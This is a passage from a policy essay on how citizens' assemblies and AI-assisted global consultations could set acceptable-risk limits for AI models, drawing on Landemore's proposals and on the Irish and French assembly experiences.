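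Landemore's August essay is about the wider question of what AI is for and what it should never do. She proposes answering it in three stages. AI chatbots would first interview huge numbers of people and draft a short global constitution within months. People would then debate the draft online in real time, with AI systems facilitating. Finally, national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts. She compares the force of the result to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but governments and campaigners invoke. A country that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to supplies of chips. She admits that many signatories of the declaration violate it daily.

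A more modest proposal from 2026 separates four jobs. Assemblies are well suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted within those limits. They are badly suited to the third job, working out what went wrong in a technical incident, which takes speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes information that would be dangerous to share. The fourth, choosing an emergency response, falls in between. Officials have to act quickly, but an assembly could set limits in advance on what they may do. If officials had worked within such limits in June, when the Commerce Department withdrew Anthropic's models, people could at least have judged the decision against them.

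This version fits the six decisions best. The assembly would decide which harms to address and how much risk to tolerate, set outer limits on the consequences, and check whether later waivers stayed within those limits. Specialists would choose the capability and the test. The assembly's decisions would have only as much force as the body that convened it promised to give them.

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance". It asks for a place in the process before it asks for any particular decision. Supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Global Citizens' Assembly. In July 2026 the campaign published a white paper and then recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's forum for governments. By September it was holding workshops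 to design a kit for any community to run its own assembly.

| Proposal | Decisions the public would make | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Global assembly, Landemore and Tang | Tolerance, through the pace of development | Trust between rivals, with no power to compel |
| Three-stage consultation, Landemore | Harm, and who should govern AI | Moral, like the Universal Declaration |
| Two main jobs for assemblies | Harm and tolerance, limits on consequence, and review of what officials did | Whatever the convening body promises |
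| Citizens' Track | None yet, but a seat where governments discuss the rules | Advisory |

### Time and secrets

Deliberation is slow. The French climate convention took almost nine months, from October 2019 to June 2020. If a similar assembly on AI had opened on 1 January 2026, it would have reported in mid-September, about two weeks after OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model. Landemore puts chatbot interviews first because only an online format is fast enough.

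Most of the delay would do no harm if the assembly decided how much risk to tolerate, because a limit set in 2024 would still have worked for Astra. DemNext even considers slowness an advantage of deliberation, because it can hold decisions back just long enough to take safety into account. But months of delay would matter for a harm that nobody foresaw. An assembly that had considered only biological weapons would have to meet again before anyone could apply its work to AI that improves itself.

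Members of an assembly can decide how many extra deaths are too many without knowing how to make a pathogen, so secrecy is a smaller obstacle than it seems. A table showing that one limit on a model's help corresponds to 10 expected deaths a year and another to 1,000 contains nothing an attacker could use. But members can't check the table. If the estimates come from a classified benchmark, or from a company that has withheld the most informative evidence, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report, the assembly may base a careful decision on the wrong numbers. Members could ask for estimates from several sources and see how far they disagree. They could also set a stricter limit when the evidence is secret, which would give companies a reason to disclose more.

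### Who frames the question and who pays

Organisers decide what members hear and which options they may choose. In the 2023 exercise, the Collective Intelligence Project wrote 92 of the 136 endings itself, though participants wrote all of the top five. It also removed some of the participants' endings because nobody could act on them, including one saying that humankind shouldn't be dabbling in AI at all. Removing them made sense for this exercise, which was meant to design tests. But that ending expressed zero tolerance for risk, and an assembly on acceptable risk would have to allow that answer.

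The way an organiser expresses a risk can matter as much as the list of options. Take the loosest tolerance in the outbreak example, 1,000 extra expected deaths a year. An organiser could describe it in any of these ways:

- 1,000 more people die each year, on average.
- Each person's chance of dying this year rises by one in 8 million.
- Each year brings an extra 1 per cent chance of an outbreak that kills 100,000 people.

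All three describe the same risk, but the second sounds negligible and the third would get most people's attention. A fair organiser would show members all of them and let people who disagree about the risk choose some of the witnesses. Critics could check this if the organiser published the briefing papers before the first session.

A related problem is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each chose the subject of the exercise they funded or took part in, and none picked the question of whether to release a model. The first stage of Landemore's proposal would rely on the companies even more, because only their chatbots reach enough people. She accepts that the chatbots aren't neutral, and cites an Economist investigation that found models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries of the World Values Survey.

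The people a chatbot can reach aren't typical either. In Navigator Research's October poll, 40 per cent of frequent AI users were more hopeful than anxious about AI and 26 per cent were more anxious. Among people who rarely or never used it, 11 per cent were more hopeful and 58 per cent more anxious. A consultation through ChatGPT would reach mostly the first group and hardly any of the second. The bias might be smaller on some questions, since 62 per cent of frequent users wanted more regulation, close to the 66 per cent of everyone. But how hopeful people are would probably affect how much risk they would accept for AI's benefits. A public body could pay for the consultation, or companies could pay into a fund that they don't control. Landemore wants the UN to convene the last stage so that the process doesn't end up belonging to the companies that started it.

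### What happened to the recommendations in Ireland and France

The best-supported objection to public deliberation is that governments ignore the results, and Ireland is the usual counterexample. In 2016 the Irish parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, whose first subject was the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. After five weekends of evidence and discussion, 64 per cent of members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason. Many politicians thought the country would not go that far. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 voters repealed the ban with 66 per cent in favour. An earlier convention of two-thirds citizens and one-third politicians had recommended same-sex marriage, which voters approved in 2015.

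Other Irish recommendations were not adopted. The same earlier convention recommended lowering the voting age to 16, but the government never put the proposal to a vote. In March 2024 the government held two referendums based on recommendations from an assembly on gender equality, but it changed the assembly's wording. Voters rejected both by large margins.

President Emmanuel Macron promised more to France's climate convention, which he set up after the "yellow vest" protests against a fuel tax. He asked 150 citizens how to cut the country's emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 in a spirit of social justice, and said he would pass their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. They produced 149 proposals. He rejected three immediately, including a lower speed limit on motorways, and ministers and parliament weakened many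 of the rest. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law passed in 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours. In February 2021, the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

The flights case is especially relevant to AI because the citizens had written a threshold. The government kept the form of the threshold and the credit for having one, but changed the number so that it affected far fewer flights. A government could do the same with an assembly's limit on expected deaths, raising it from 10 to 1,000 under industry pressure while still calling it the people's limit.

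Ireland did better partly because its constitution can change only by referendum. Politicians had to ask voters anyway, and the assembly helped them find a proposal that voters would accept. The subject was also narrow enough to settle with one ballot, whereas the French members wrote a whole programme, and ministers could drop parts of it. How much added risk to accept from an AI model is closer to the Irish question. But no constitution requires a referendum on it, and a global assembly would have no parliament to report to.

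In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that large numbers of people can take part in an online consultation and still have no real influence unless an institution commits to using what they say. For an AI threshold, a legislature could partly address this by promising, before the assembly met, to vote by a fixed date on the exact number the members chose. It could also promise that anyone who wanted a looser threshold would have to propose it as an amendment under their own name.
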